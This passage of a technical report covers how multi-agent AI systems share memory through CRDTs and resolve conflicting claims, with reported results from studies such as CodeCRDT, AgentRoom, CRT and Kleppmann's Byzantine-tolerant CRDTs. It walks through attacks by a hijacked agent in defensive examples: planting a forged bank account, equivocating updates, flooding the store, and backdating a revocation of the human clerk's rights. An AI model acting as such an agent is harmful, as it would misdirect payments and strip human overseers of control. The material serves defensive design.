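$$\{v \mid \mathrm{wr}(v) \in O \text{ and no } \mathrm{wr}(u) \in O \text{ has } \mathrm{wr}(v) \to \mathrm{wr}(u)\}.$$

Version vectors gave the same result earlier, when the store kept both 9020 and 6615 until the clerk resolved the conflict.

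Automatically choosing one of several concurrent values can have odd results. In an example from Preguiça, a register shows the largest of its concurrent values. One replica writes 4 while another writes 5, and the first replica switches to 5 when it receives that write. The second replica, which has not yet received the 4, then replaces 5 with 2. The remaining concurrent values are 4 and 2, so the first replica goes back to 4. The original design of this register was incorrect because it discarded losing values such as the 4 too early.

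*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' memory. It stores claims and retractions permanently and merges replicas by taking their union. If a question should have one answer but the surviving claims give several, StateFuse reports a conflict. A separate step can then choose an answer or abstain, without changing the stored history.

On 282 benchmark questions with conflicting facts, StateFuse and a memory that kept only the latest value both scored 97.5%, largely because the latest fact was often right. When StateFuse abstained on close conflicts, its accuracy fell to 64.9%. It left about a third of the questions unanswered but avoided very few mistakes, with 2.1% of answers wrong compared with at most 2.5% before. Abstaining worked better in simulated tasks where agents could verify facts before acting. Agents that kept conflicting values and abstained when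 unsure succeeded every time, while those that kept only one value succeeded 60% of the time and acted confidently on a wrong value in the other 40%. The purchasing team's situation is closer to these simulated tasks, because the clerk can phone the supplier.

### A removed supplier comes back

The approved suppliers need a set that allows removals. The method described earlier, with one growing set of additions and another of removals, has a drawback. Once a supplier is in the set of removals, no later addition can restore it. An *add-wins set* solves this by giving each addition a unique tag:

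1. Add. The replica creates a new tag, such as its own name and a number, and sends it with the supplier's name.
2. Remove. The replica looks up the tags it holds for that supplier and tells the others to delete those tags.
3. Read. A supplier is in the set if at least one of its tags remains.

Suppose Calder, a supplier, loses its insurance. The clerk removes Calder from the approved list while working offline. At the office, the research agent, working from an old price comparison, adds it again.

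| Step | Tags on the clerk's laptop | Tags on the office replica |
|---|---|---|
| Both replicas list Calder | intake-1 | intake-1 |
| The clerk removes Calder | None | intake-1 |
| The research agent adds Calder again | None | intake-1, research-1 |
| The laptop reconnects | research-1 | research-1 |

The clerk's removal covers only `intake-1`, the tag on the laptop at the time. The new tag survives, so the merged set contains Calder. *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems* (2017) gives a machine-checked proof that replicas of such a set converge, but the proof does not cover whether Calder should be on the list.

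Almeida favours this rule because a removal cancels only additions that the remover could have seen. That makes sense for a shopping cart, where a concurrent addition probably reflects something the customer wants. Here, the research agent learned nothing new about Calder and only repeated an old belief, but the set treats the repetition as a new approval.

An add-wins set can also reach a state that no sequence of individual changes would produce. Suppose the team wants one courier. The clerk adds Aster and removes Birch, and at the same time the intake agent adds Birch and removes Aster. After the merge, both couriers are approved. If the changes had happened one at a time, the last removal would have left at least one courier off the list.

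The tags also take up space. *An optimized conflict-free replicated set* (2012) describes a basic version that keeps a permanent marker, called a tombstone, for each removed tag. Almeida's version needs no tombstones, because causal delivery ensures that each addition arrives before any removal that refers to it.

### Letting removals win

In a *remove-wins set*, a supplier stays on the list only if someone added it after every removal. The two rules can be written as

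$$\text{add-wins: some } \mathrm{add}(e) \text{ has no } \mathrm{rmv}(e) \text{ with } \mathrm{add}(e) \to \mathrm{rmv}(e),$$

$$\text{remove-wins: some } \mathrm{add}(e) \text{ has } \mathrm{rmv}(e) \to \mathrm{add}(e) \text{ for every } \mathrm{rmv}(e).$$

Calder would now stay off the list, because the research agent's replica had not received the clerk's removal when the agent added Calder.

The drawback is that an outdated removal can cancel a valid approval. Suppose Calder renews its insurance and the clerk approves Calder again, while the intake agent removes Calder because of the old expiry date. The merged set excludes Calder, and orders have to wait until someone notices. In the courier example, the team would have no courier.

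A remove-wins set is also harder to build. As *Remove-Win* (2019) explains, a removal can reach a replica very late and wrongly delete a newer addition. The paper's design therefore sends each addition with a record of the removals that the adding replica had already seen.

StateFuse lets an agent retract either one particular claim or every claim with the same content. The second option is stricter because it also suppresses matching claims that arrive later. If the team stored approvals as claims, retracting every "Calder is approved" claim this way could block a genuine approval a year later.

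Preguiça describes a set by Rijo and colleagues that offers both rules. An ordinary removal loses to a concurrent addition, while a strong removal wins. The clerk could use a strong removal for a suspected fraud, and the intake agent could use an ordinary one for inactive suppliers.

Neither rule prevents every mistake by an agent with old data. Suppose the research agent reads the list at 10:00, the clerk's removal reaches the agent's replica at 10:01, and the agent adds Calder at 10:02. Because the removal reached the replica first, the addition counts as later and both rules keep Calder. Checking the list's current version against the version the agent read would prevent this.

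A similar problem arises if the clerk deletes Calder's whole supplier record while the intake agent updates its phone number. Preguiça describes three ways to merge these changes. Resetting each field separately leaves a record with only the new phone number. Letting the deletion win removes the whole record, and letting the update win restores all of it, including the old bank account.

The purchasing team could therefore use these types:

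| Entry | Type | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Case notes | Grow-only set | Deal with notes that contradict each other |
| Approved suppliers | Set with ordinary and strong removals | Get the latest removals before ordering |
| Supplier's bank account | Multi-value register | Hold payments while there is more than one number, and get the latest value before paying |
| Budget left | Counter with an allowance for each spender | Transfer allowances when one runs out |

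### Text that merges but makes no sense

Agents also write plans, emails and code together, and these need a *text sequence*. Inserting a character shifts the position of every character after it. In Preguiça's example, two writers start with "012345". One inserts A before the 2, and the other inserts B before the 4. If a replica that already has the A inserts B at its original position, B lands before the 3 instead, giving "01A2B345". A sequence CRDT can avoid this by giving each character a permanent identifier. It then places B between the 3 and the 4, so every replica ends up with "01A23B45".

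Suppose an email to a supplier offers "400 per unit". The research agent replaces 400 with 450, and the payments agent concurrently replaces it with 480. The merge deletes the old number and keeps both insertions, so every replica might show "450480 per unit". The replicas have converged without losing either agent's work, but the offer makes no sense.

In an example from *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), two agents insert incompatible definitions of a function at the same place. Both definitions survive, and the program no longer compiles. A CRDT that stores whole values, such as a multi-value register for the price, would have exposed the disagreement in the email. It wouldn't expose a conflict between two files that are each valid alone.

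### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested agents that write code in one shared document. Yjs, an open-source CRDT library, merges their edits. One agent writes an outline of the program with placeholders for the missing parts. Up to five others watch the document, choose placeholders and fill them in without sending each other messages.

To claim a placeholder, an agent writes its name in a shared table, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that its name is still there. The table uses last-writer-wins, so only one name survives once the replicas converge. Pugachev's proof that two agents can't both claim a placeholder assumes that the replicas converge during the wait. But the paper gives a median update delay of 50 milliseconds, and 200 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. With these delays, two agents could each see their own name and start the same work. Elsewhere the paper reports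 delays under 10 milliseconds, which would make this unlikely.

Pugachev ran six small web-programming tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with agents working in turn, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Change in time with parallel agents | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% |
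| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | +39.4% | +189% |

Parallel agents were slower on the three tasks where they wrote far more code. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to this extra code and notes that parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six tasks. But taking less time per character doesn't help a user who waits longer for the finished program, unless the extra code makes it better. A language model rated the parallel agents' programs 25% higher for performance, 7.7% lower for code quality and only 1% higher overall.

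All the replicas converged, and no run needed a person to resolve a merge. But Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs and found conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. The paper reports that these conflicts occurred at a rate of 5–10%, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. An average of those two rates can't be below 20%, so the inspection shows that such conflicts occur but gives no reliable estimate of how often. The experiment also doesn't show whether CRDTs work better than other ways of sharing a document, because both groups used the same system.

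### AgentRoom

Cho and Lee's AgentRoom adds explicit coordination to a shared workspace that merges concurrent file edits. Agents can claim a file, post messages and see what others are doing. The claim tool returns an error if another agent already holds the file. Claims are advisory, so an agent can still edit a file it has not claimed.

In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files. The same model then scored the results from 0 to 1.

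| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and coding in successive phases | 0.333 | 6 | 0.197 |
| Two agents in separate workspaces, merged afterwards | 0.456 | 12 | 0.178 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 | 0.222 |
| Two agents in a shared CRDT workspace | 0.575 | 11 | 0.155 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 | 0.188 |
| Full AgentRoom, with file claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 | 0.140 |

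Full AgentRoom scored higher than separate workspaces ($p = 0.003$), successive phases ($p = 0.006$) and one agent ($p = 0.027$). The comparison with one agent is uneven because two agents used about twice as much computing time.

The results do not establish a benefit from the smaller steps. The shared workspace alone scored 0.031 higher than one agent, and adding instructions raised the score by another 0.013. The claim and message tools raised it by 0.081, but the confidence interval for that step includes zero. Comparing the shared workspace alone directly with full AgentRoom, using the figures in the table, gives $p \approx 0.13$.

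Cho and Lee conclude that coordination matters more than CRDT merging. Two of their other results make this doubtful, because in both the shared workspace accounted for almost all of the improvement. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the shared workspace alone scored 0.657 in 7 runs and full AgentRoom scored 0.662 in 17. When Cho and Lee ran the Sonnet agents' finished programs and checked ten functions, full AgentRoom passed an average of 5.06 checks, the shared workspace alone 4.91, one agent 3.67 and separate workspaces 1.00.

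Separate workspaces did badly partly because of how Cho and Lee merged them. When both agents created a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one, so one agent's main server file silently overwrote the other's. Geng and Neubig found that separate copies worked better than a shared workspace, so the poor result here may be due more to the overwriting than to the separation.

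The strongest statistical result is that agents gave up early, typically after writing a single file, less often with full AgentRoom than with one agent. Across four tasks and three models, this happened in 5 of 94 runs with full AgentRoom and 40 of 131 with one agent. The result supports using two agents with AgentRoom over using one, but doesn't show how much the merging or the claims contributed. With Sonnet on the ledger task, the mean score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

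Claims reduce the chance that agents edit the same file, but they cannot ensure that different files fit together. In one AgentRoom run, agents writing Rust code defined the same four data types in two files, with slightly different contents. Cho and Lee excluded this run from their average. Following claims strictly may not be ideal either. Runs in which agents changed at least one unclaimed file scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.58 for the others. This is only a correlation, but the logs include cases where an agent fixed a teammate's error or wrote a file that a teammate had claimed but not yet created.

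### The order in which agents read merged entries

A set has no order, but a language model reads the set's entries in order. Two replicas can therefore hold the same case notes and still give their agents different prompts.

*Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (Baquero and Brito, 2026) reports a related effect in model caches, the internal state a model builds as it processes text. Two agents each processed half of a problem, and a third answered from their joined caches. Reversing the order of the caches changed accuracy by 6 percentage points with one small model and 19 with another, and the better order was hard to predict.

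Baquero and Brito stored the caches as a set that merges by union, then sorted them by a value calculated from their contents. Every replica therefore presented the caches in the same order, and receiving the same cache twice had no effect. In every test on the first model, accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that achieved with the best order. A shared memory can do the same with text by sorting notes by a fixed rule before an agent reads them. With more than two agents, however, merging collected the pieces but did not get the model to combine them into an answer.

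## Choosing between contradictory claims

A multi-value register can hold both 9020 and 6615, but the payments agent can send the money to only one account. The team can keep both values and wait, ask a person, have a language model merge or judge the claims, rank the sources, or score the evidence. Account numbers are a hard case because no one can tell from the digits which one is right.

### Keeping both values

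Keeping both values loses nothing, but an agent that reads both may use the wrong one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) tested two small language models on 74 questions about facts that had changed. Each prompt contained four numbered statements and explained that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones. When the new fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. With the old fact in place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the old fact. The drop may be smaller for account numbers, because the new facts in this test were invented and the old ones often matched what the models had learned in training.

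A store that keeps both values should therefore mark their status. In Qin and Lu's *Memory of Memory* (2026), a value is current, superseded or contested, among other states, and each value links to the one it replaced. If someone raises a budget from 30,000 to 50,000 and later retracts the change, the store follows the link back and restores 30,000. It did this in every test, while a store that overwrites old values never could. Removing superseded statements from what the agent retrieved also cut outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9% on questions about updated facts. This result is more informative than the first, which follows from the design.

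Labelling a memory as contested may not stop an agent from relying on it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates an old memory, and found that models that recognized an outdated memory did not always act on the update. This is a further reason to withhold contested account numbers from the payments agent instead of only labelling them.

### Asking a person

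The clerk can settle the dispute by calling the supplier, but this takes time, so the team should reserve calls for conflicts where a wrong value would be expensive. Before calling, the clerk needs to see both values and their sources.

### Letting a model merge the claims

Merging works for statements that can both be true. In *FadeMem* (2026), a language model compares each new memory with similar stored ones. If the two are compatible, both stay. If one is more general, the model combines them. If they contradict each other, a formula weakens the older one, so the system still favors the newer claim, as last-writer-wins does.

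*S-Bus* compares merging with version checks on 45 pairs of conflicting edits, using GPT-4o-mini. The version check caught all 45 conflicts, and every retry succeeded. Merging took a median of 4.4 seconds, against 2.4 for a rejection and retry. In two-thirds of cases, two runs of the same merge shared less than 60% of their combined vocabulary. Differently worded merges can mean the same thing, and these measurements do not show which method kept the right facts. But if two replicas each ran the merge, they could end up with different text, so it is safer for one replica to do the merge and send the result to the others.

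### Letting a model judge the claims

A model can also choose between claims, using evidence that no simple rule covers, such as a note explaining that an account belongs to a different branch. But its choice may depend on how often a claim appears. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. When a social media claim appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's, even if both copies came from the same user. They still preferred the government's claim when the social media claim appeared once with two users named as its sources.

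Instructions to ignore repetition helped only partly. The models also rarely declined to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role. It stores each claim with a status, uses rules to catch conflicts that a program can check, such as overlapping bookings, and uses a model only for the rest. It keeps the losing claims. On 75 questions with conflicting evidence, it answered 97% correctly, compared with 60% for a plain model judge and 61% for a majority vote, all using the same model.

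The sources in that test had neutral labels, so the deciding clues presumably came from the text or from the model's general knowledge. Neither would help much in choosing between two account numbers. A version of LatticeMind for tracking software projects ranks the evidence first, then favors the newer claim, and uses a model only if there is still a tie. It scored 0.83 on synthetic project histories, against 0.70 for the best summary written by a model. On real code histories it scored 0.51, while a plain summary scored 0.61.

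### Ranking and scoring the evidence

A fixed ranking of writers takes little computation and gives the same answer every time. The team could rank the clerk's claims above the intake agent's, and the intake agent's above the research agent's. This fails if the highest-ranked writer is out of date or controlled by an attacker, and it cannot settle a conflict between two claims of equal rank.

Jlassi and colleagues built the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), which combines the type of evidence with its age and the writer's track record. It uses fixed arithmetic and no language model. Every write goes through four stages:

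1. Check the evidence. The agent submits a claim in a fixed format, and CRT rejects it if it contains extra fields, so an agent cannot assign itself authority. CRT then calculates a *verified confidence* by multiplying a rating for the type of evidence by its relevance. The ratings are 1.00 for confirmed user input, 0.90 for a database record, 0.85 for tool output, 0.75 for a document, 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim and 0.10 for unsigned evidence. An invalid signature leads to rejection. CRT stores the agent's own stated confidence but never uses it.
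2. Look for loops and lock the entry. If the value keeps switching back and forth, CRT freezes the entry. Otherwise it locks the entry for this write, and any other writer has to retry.
3. Score the claims. If the new claim contradicts the stored one, CRT compares their scores.
4. Save the result. The winner becomes active and the loser goes into an archive. Each record includes a hash of its content and links to earlier records.

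The freeze would stop a hijacked agent from replacing the account number after every correction. It could also block the clerk's next correction, so someone must be able to lift it.

With the default equal weights, the score is

$$\Psi = \frac{R + C + T}{3}, \qquad R = 2^{-\text{age}/h}.$$

$R$ is recency, which by default halves every $h = 24$ hours. $C$ is the verified confidence. $T$ is trust, the share of the writer's past claims in this subject area that outside checks found correct. A new writer starts at 0.5 in each subject, and without new results, trust moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days.

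If the scores differ by at least 0.05, CRT chooses the claim with the higher score. Otherwise it abstains, keeping both claims but leaving the existing one active and marking the new one as pending.

### When age beats evidence

Suppose a database record gives the supplier's account as 9020, and an agent claims without evidence that it is 6615. Both writers have a trust of 0.5, and both claims have a relevance of 1.

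| Age of the record | Record's score | New claim's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.800 | (1 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.600 | The record wins |
| 1 day | (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.633 | 0.600 | Both kept, record active |
| 3 days | (0.125 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.508 | 0.600 | The unsupported claim wins |

The unsupported claim wins once the record is two days old. Even unsigned evidence, with a rating of 0.10, would win after 4.3 days. If CRT accepted the forged email as a document, the email would score 0.750 and immediately replace the day-old record. Jlassi and colleagues acknowledge that a writer with a valid signing key can misrepresent the type of its evidence.

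A one-day half-life suits a fact that changes daily, but a bank account number does not become half as credible overnight. With a half-life of 30 days, the unsupported claim would take 60 days to outscore the record. If the team removed recency and gave evidence and trust equal weight, the record would score 0.70 and the claim 0.40, however old the record was. But a new database record would then tie with an old one. A real change of account would stay pending until the clerk confirmed it, a delay that is acceptable for a bank account but not for an exchange rate.

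An agent can also make old information look new, because CRT calculates the recency score from a timestamp in the submitted claim. Under the published formula, a timestamp one day in the future would give a recency of 2, although the total score is supposed to stay between 0 and 1. An implementation needs to reject future timestamps. CRT records when each claim arrived but doesn't use this time in the score. Using it would prevent agents from faking recency, but a two-year-old invoice would look new if an agent read it today. The date of the evidence would be a better basis, if the store can verify it.

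### What abstaining gains and costs

Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with last-writer-wins on three sets of conflicts: rumours on Twitter (PHEME), questions answered from web sources (QACC), and a synthetic test of agents' memory (MSM). They counted a wrong overwrite whenever a rule selected a false value even though the true one was among the candidates.

| Test and rule | Cases decided | Correct, of those decided | Correct, of all cases | Wrong overwrites, of those decided |
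|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, last-writer-wins | 100% | 16.0% | 16.0% | Not measurable |
| PHEME, CRT | 73.7% | 17.7% | 13.0% | Not measurable |
| QACC, last-writer-wins | 89.5% | 38.4% | 34.3% | 12.2% |
| QACC, CRT | 20.6% | 42.2% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| MSM, last-writer-wins | 96.6% | 58.8% | 56.8% | 23.3% |
| MSM, CRT | 57.7% | 69.2% | 39.9% | 12.7% |

Both reductions in wrong overwrites were statistically significant. The gain in accuracy on decided cases was significant only on MSM. CRT gave fewer correct answers overall on all three tests because it left so many cases undecided.

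On QACC, the improvement seems to come mostly from abstaining. Every claim had the same recency and trust, so a rule that used only trust could not separate rival answers. It still decided 85 cases, presumably those with a single candidate. CRT decided 17 more, of which seven were correct and four were wrong overwrites. Those 17 cases are too few to show that its evidence score chooses well. On MSM, CRT's scoring helped more, but largely because of trust. When CRT used evidence alone, its rate of wrong overwrites was 24.2%, slightly worse than last-writer-wins. The trust scores came from earlier cases with known answers, which a new team would not have.

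Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a wrong overwrite. Compared with last-writer-wins, CRT avoided 523 wrong overwrites on MSM but left 1,342 more cases undecided. Counting only these two effects, abstaining is better if a wrong overwrite is more than 2.6 times as harmful as an undecided case. On QACC, the threshold is 6.8 times. Sending a payment to a thief is easily harmful enough to exceed both thresholds. But CRT's abstention does not put the payment on hold, because the existing number stays active. If that number is wrong, the payments agent will still use it unless the agent also checks for pending claims.

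CRT also failed to reproduce its results when writers submitted claims at the same time. When it replayed writes one by one, it reached the same state every time. When writes were concurrent, it reached the same state in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. It lost no claims, but which ones it labeled "active" or "pending" varied between runs. For the purchasing team, timing could therefore determine which account gets paid. Jlassi and colleagues trace the problem to a race condition within the program and say it needs fixing before several writers use the system.

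### Estimating truth and reliability together

CRT needs outside checks to learn which writers to trust. *Truth discovery* estimates the accuracy of sources and the truth of their claims together, without known answers. Sources often conflict; *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports that websites disagreed on 70% of the data items in a study of stock and flight information.

The algorithm in *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) first assumes that all sources are equally accurate. It uses this to estimate which claims are true, then uses those claims to update each source's accuracy, and repeats until the estimates settle. If source $S$ is right with probability $A(S)$ and a question has $n$ equally likely wrong answers, the source adds

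$$\log_2 \frac{n\,A(S)}{1 - A(S)}$$

to the score of the answer it gives.

Suppose the research agent looks up the phone number that the clerk will call to confirm the account. An official register, which is right 90% of the time, lists one number. Two directories, each right 60% of the time, both list a different one. If there are five possible wrong answers, the register adds 5.5 to its number's score and each directory adds 2.9 to the other's, so the directories' number is chosen, 5.8 to 5.5.

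If one directory copied the other, the second listing adds little evidence. Dong and colleagues count only the share of a source's vote that is likely to be independent. If the second directory copies 80% of its entries, its vote falls to 0.6. The directories' total drops to 3.5, and the method accepts the register's claim.

Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Two independent directories with this accuracy would give the same wrong answer to about 3% of questions, but that would rise to 33% if one copied 80% of its entries from the other. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence, because copying would raise them only from 36% to 55%. The algorithm has to check for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a widely copied source wins the early votes, is rated as accurate as a result, and gains more weight.

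Dong and colleagues tested this on lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores. Simple voting found the right author lists for 71 of 100 books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79, and accounting for copying as well raised it to 87. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) warns that methods for detecting direct copying may miss more complex patterns, such as several sources copying from one. A small team has too few claims per writer for reliable estimates. Jlassi and colleagues also point out that a live memory has to resolve each write as it arrives.

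### Copies among agents

Agents copy each other too. Suppose the intake agent quotes the forged email in a case note, the research agent repeats the number in a summary, and the payments agent cites the summary. Three agents now agree, but all their evidence comes from one email. A vote among validators has the same weakness if they all rely on that email.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how such copies affect model judges by giving four models news reports that made false claims about invented people and measuring how often each model accepted the claim.

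| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increase from one report to three was significant only for the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to the label, but it then also rejected true claims. It seems to have treated the label as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

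Showing the judge only one report from each group of copies worked better. In a simulated news stream, this lowered the share of copied lies that the judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. Simply requiring two separate groups of reports was much weaker, letting through 57% of the copied lies. The detector missed 8% of lightly edited copies, and each missed copy looked like a new source, so an attacker could succeed by sending more edited copies.

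The same text-comparison detector found none of the copies that language models had reworded. A second detector checked each report for names and numbers missing from the earlier one. It caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded copies, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source. Neither detector can catch sources that agree on a lie and write separate reports.

A shared memory has an advantage over a news reader if it records what each agent read, because it can then trace the note, the summary and the citation back to one email without comparing their wording.

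The purchasing team should use such records to show the clerk where each bank account number came from. A model judge is more useful for the conflicting notes about PostgreSQL and DynamoDB, because it may detect that they describe different parts of the stock system. The clerk can then check whether this is correct before the team buys the support contract.

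## Tolerating writers and replicas that lie

Tracing a bank account number back to its source works only if the records are genuine. A compromised replica could show the clerk one history and the payments agent another, each complete and consistent. Participants can guard against this in two ways, though neither shows that a recorded value is true. They can link their writes so that conflicting histories can be detected, however many participants lie. They can also vote on each write to agree on a single value, but this works only if more than two-thirds of them are honest.

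### Two versions of one update

Replicas often work out what to send each other by comparing version vectors, which list the highest-numbered update received from every replica. If two replicas have the same vector, they assume they hold the same updates and exchange nothing. *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* (Kleppmann, 2022) shows how a lying replica can defeat this check through equivocation, which here means sending them different updates under the same number, so that their vectors match even though their updates differ.

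Suppose an attacker controls the intake agent's replica and sends out two versions of its fifth update.

| | Clerk's replica | Payments agent's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Update 5 from the intake replica | Account is 9020 | Account is 7733 |
| Vector [intake, clerk, payments] | [5,2,3] | [5,2,3] |

The vectors match, so the two replicas never compare the account numbers. The clerk sees the right account while the payments agent sends money to the attacker's. Signatures alone do not prevent this, because the intake replica can sign both versions.

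### Naming a write by its hash

Kleppmann's remedy is to identify each update by a cryptographic hash instead of a number.

1. Write. The update contains the change itself and the hashes of its predecessors, which are the latest updates its writer had seen. The hash of all this becomes the update's name.
2. Compare. Two replicas exchange the hashes of their *heads*, the updates that no later update refers to. If the heads match, so do the entire histories behind them.
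3. Catch up. If the heads differ, the replicas follow the links back to the updates they have in common and send each other the rest.
4. Deliver. A replica holds back an update until it has all of that update's predecessors.

The two versions of update 5 have different contents and therefore different hashes. When the clerk's replica and the payments agent's replica next compare heads, they find a mismatch and exchange updates. Both then hold 9020 and 7733, and a multi-value register shows the conflict. Nobody can quietly rewrite an old case note either, because changing the text would change the note's hash and break the links from later updates. The comparison needs little data, since a replica with three heads and 256-bit hashes can summarise its whole history in 96 bytes.

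An attacker can also try to send an update that some replicas accept and others reject. For example, the intake replica could give two suppliers the same tag in the approved set. If replicas allow each tag only once, each would keep whichever supplier it received first, so their lists could differ. Using the update's hash as the tag prevents this.

Some checks depend on earlier updates. For example, a replica might accept the removal of a tag only if the tag exists. Kleppmann's rule is to judge each update only against the updates it links back to, which are the same on every replica.

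### What survives any number of liars

With these changes, honest replicas can converge even if liars outnumber them. This requires every pair of honest replicas to be able to communicate, either directly or through other honest replicas. It also assumes that messages get through after enough retries, that no one can produce two updates with the same hash, and that all honest replicas apply the same rule for accepting updates. If the clerk and the payments agent could reach each other only through the compromised intake replica, that replica could indefinitely prevent them from converging.

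Kleppmann and Howard had already proved that honest replicas eventually receive the same updates. Kleppmann conjectures that most operation-based CRDTs then converge. In *On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Setups*, Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein (2021) show that a subclass of CRDTs provides strong eventual consistency with any number of Byzantine participants, without detecting, preventing or repairing equivocation. They conjecture that only one operation-based design can do this for operations whose order matters.

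The method needs no honest majority because a CRDT can keep both messages instead of choosing between them. Protocols that force every replica to accept the same message as update 5 need more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest. The drawbacks are that the purchasing team sees a conflict instead of an account number, and that the payments agent can still pay 7733 before its replica has compared heads with the clerk's.

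### False entries and floods

A hash can be used to detect changes to an update, but not to check whether its contents are true. A hijacked agent can still add a well-formed false note unless the store restricts which entries that agent may change.

A lying replica can also flood the store by creating thousands of updates that all appear concurrent, which honest replicas will store and pass on. Almeida and Shapiro (2024) point out in *The Blocklace* that a single liar can create more apparent concurrency than all the honest participants together. If the updates set the supplier's bank account, the clerk might have to look through thousands of competing account numbers.

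Their remedy is to have each writer sign the hash of its update and to use the signed hash as the update's name. Merely including a writer's public key in the update would not work, because a liar could insert someone else's. An honest writer works in sequence, so each of its updates links back, directly or through others, to its previous one. Writing $a \prec b$ for "$b$ links back to $a$", two different updates $a$ and $b$ with the same signer prove equivocation if

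$$a \not\prec b \quad \text{and} \quad b \not\prec a.$$

Anyone who holds both updates can check this. Each honest replica stores the proof and then refuses new updates from the liar. It also holds back updates from other participants until they acknowledge the proof, since an accomplice could otherwise keep passing on the liar's updates. An accomplice that never acknowledges the proof looks the same as an honest participant with a slow connection, so nobody can prove its guilt, but its updates stay on hold.

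Almeida and Shapiro show that each liar can therefore do only a finite amount of harm, but they do not say how much, because exclusion starts only after the proof has spread. The method also assumes a fixed set of participants with one key each. Kleppmann doubts that exclusion helps in an open network, where a banned participant can return under a new name.

In *ERA*, Dougal (2026) raises a practical objection based on experience with the messaging protocol Matrix. Honest users can also appear to equivocate if they restore an old backup, because their device loses its latest messages and continues from an earlier point. Teams of agents could have the same problem if two instances of one agent worked in parallel under the same key, so each instance would need its own key.

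### Administrators who revoke each other

Permissions are harder to merge than notes. Suppose the clerk and the research agent can both change permissions, and an attacker hijacks the agent. At noon the clerk revokes the agent's rights. After receiving this update, the agent issues its own update revoking the clerk's rights, but links it only to updates from before noon. The two revocations therefore appear concurrent, and each would have been valid without the other.

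Dougal calls this trick *backdating*. The links would look the same if the agent had honestly revoked the clerk's rights before hearing about the clerk's decision, so no rule based only on the links can distinguish the two cases. Attackers can exploit the obvious ways of breaking the tie.

| Rule | What a hijacked administrator can do |
|---|---|
| Apply both revocations | Remove the clerk as well |
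| Apply neither | Cancel its own removal |
| The senior administrator wins | Overturn any removal, if it is the senior one |
| The update with the lower hash wins | Reword its update until the hash is low enough |
| Administrators vote | Backdate the appointment of fake administrators |

ERA, Dougal's proposal, adds an arbiter that both administrators trust. The arbiter periodically publishes a signed list of the latest updates it has received. These updates, and any earlier ones they link to that are not yet in a list, form an *epoch*. Replicas apply the epochs in order. If the agent's backdated reply arrives after the arbiter has published the epoch containing the clerk's revocation, the reply falls into a later epoch and has no effect, because the agent no longer has any rights.

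Writers don't have to wait for the arbiter. But until it publishes the next epoch, writes that arrive later can still undo recent changes, so a team might wait for that epoch before acting on a permission change. The arbiter could also cheat by signing two conflicting lists. Its signatures would prove the fraud, but replicas might already have reordered their history.

The purchasing team can avoid the duel by making the clerk its only administrator. Matrix has introduced a similar "Creator" role that nobody can revoke. But if an attacker takes over the clerk's account, the team has no remedy within the store.

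### Agreeing on one account number

The store still needs a way to settle on a single account number without trusting any one machine. In Byzantine consensus, $N$ replicas vote on each numbered change, and a change takes effect when $q$ of them have signed it. The number $q$ is the quorum, and the signatures form a certificate. Up to $f$ replicas may lie, but honest replicas never sign two different values for the same numbered change.

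He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, set out how large the quorum has to be. Suppose 9020 and 7733 both obtained certificates for change 8. Each certificate has at least $q$ signers, and there are only $N$ replicas, so at least $2q - N$ replicas signed both. If this overlap is larger than $f$, it includes an honest replica, which would not have signed twice. Conflicting certificates are therefore impossible if

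$$2q - N > f.$$

The quorum must also be small enough to reach when every liar refuses to sign:

$$q \leq N - f.$$

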